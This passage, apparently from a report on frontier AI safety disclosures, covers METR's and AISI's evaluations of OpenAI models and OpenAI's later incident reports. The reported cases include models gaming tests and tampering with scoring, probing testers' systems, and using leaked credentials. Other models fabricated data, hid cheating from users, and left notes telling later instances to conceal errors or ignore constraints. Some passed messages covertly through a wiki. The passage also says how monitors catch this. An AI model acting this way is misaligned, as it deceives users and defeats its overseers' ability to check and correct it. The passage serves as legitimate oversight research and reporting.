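OpenAI also summarised METR's evaluation in the card, including the unusually high rate of detected cheating, but left out the three estimates. A reader of the card alone would learn that the result was unreliable, but not that the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, though it is defensible to omit numbers that METR itself did not trust. OpenAI suggested that the cheating came from better instruction following and from training the model to persist. METR likewise thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

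METR had more access than a customer, including to Sol's raw chain of thought, but gave up some independence in exchange. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. It therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

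METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared it. METR argues that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to hide it. This is reasonable, but it means that a low rate of misbehaviour in a later card will not be good news on its own. METR thinks that confirming a real improvement would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

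### The AI Security Institute's cheating study

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, is a dedicated study of cheating. The UK institute's cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Because the task requires some hacking, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Examples would include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the system that runs the test.

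AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in each model's reasoning and actions. It adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had already found. The monitor still misses some cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's July card gives AISI's rates as 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI thinks this suggests that training details matter more than capability.

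AISI found that Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.5, while METR found that it cheated more often than any other public model. These results seem to conflict, but the two organisations used very different tasks and drew different lines between a clever solution and a forbidden one. AISI also probably missed more of GPT-5.5's cheating, because it could read Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's. Correcting for that would make Sol look better by comparison and widen the disagreement with METR. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore no more meaningful than a single hallucination rate.

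In the worst incident, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, and this set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI does not name the model, but OpenAI's card describes what is evidently the same incident and identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

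OpenAI had also reported cheating before, writing in the o3 card that METR had found it in roughly 1% of task attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task that involved making a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer.

Asking a model whether it has cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and did it anyway.

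OpenAI's card describes another AISI test, in which models had to reach impossibly good scores on machine learning tasks. Sol's reasoning often described its methods as cheating, but its summaries for the user played them down or left them out. AISI found that monitors that could read Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that could see only its actions. Customers and most outside testers can't read the raw reasoning, so they are likely to miss cheating that OpenAI could see.

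### What OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

In the July card, OpenAI reported that it had searched simulated ChatGPT conversations with Sol for new kinds of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the model's developers or users intend) and found none. Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described failures that its existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to that model and built new tests from the failures. A search of chat conversations is weak evidence of what a model will do when it works alone for hours.

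Outsiders found the next problem without testing a model. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents were using the site as a message board, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

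The researchers published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. CTech cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. This is one of the few cases with public evidence that the developer knew, and that evidence came from Reuters rather than the posts.

On 16 September, OpenAI published the framework it had promised for reporting such incidents, along with six more cases. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. Developers publish a card when they release a model, so most of these cases may have had no card to appear in.

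Some of the behaviour resembled what OpenAI had already described. An internal model that was answering questions about company earnings searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and used one it found. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In Sol's card, OpenAI had reported fabricated results and the use of credentials without permission. Other models uploaded data to temporary file-sharing sites so that they could cite it as a source. OpenAI had listed uploads to unapproved services in its card as an example of serious misbehaviour, but had not mentioned this reason for them.

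When a conversation grows too long, a model condenses it into a summary and continues from that. While OpenAI was training Sol, the model wrote summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. The alignment section of Sol's card, published two months earlier, does not describe this.

OpenAI may well have known about it by then. METR wrote in June that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. That could be the same behaviour, since a summary works as a message from the model to its later self, but METR's description is too brief to be sure. If it is, the first public hint came from an outside report that OpenAI had reviewed, rather than from the card.

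An unreleased model related to Astra did something similar, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Some contained instructions for the model to disregard its constraints. According to 李's Chinese news report, *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, some contained instructions for later versions to see themselves as the user's equal, with no duty to obey.

The same report describes models that used internal software as a message board to share answers while working on tasks. This is a problem for OpenAI's test results as well as for its control over the models. Testers normally assume that each run is independent. If one model solves a task and 99 others copy its answer, the result looks like 100 successes but provides little more evidence than one. An outsider who re-ran the test with isolated copies could get a much lower score and have no way of knowing why.

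OpenAI's disclosures make it look worse than a company that discloses nothing, and a candid system card has the same effect. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists individual cases of misbehaviour, which METR found mostly in public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.
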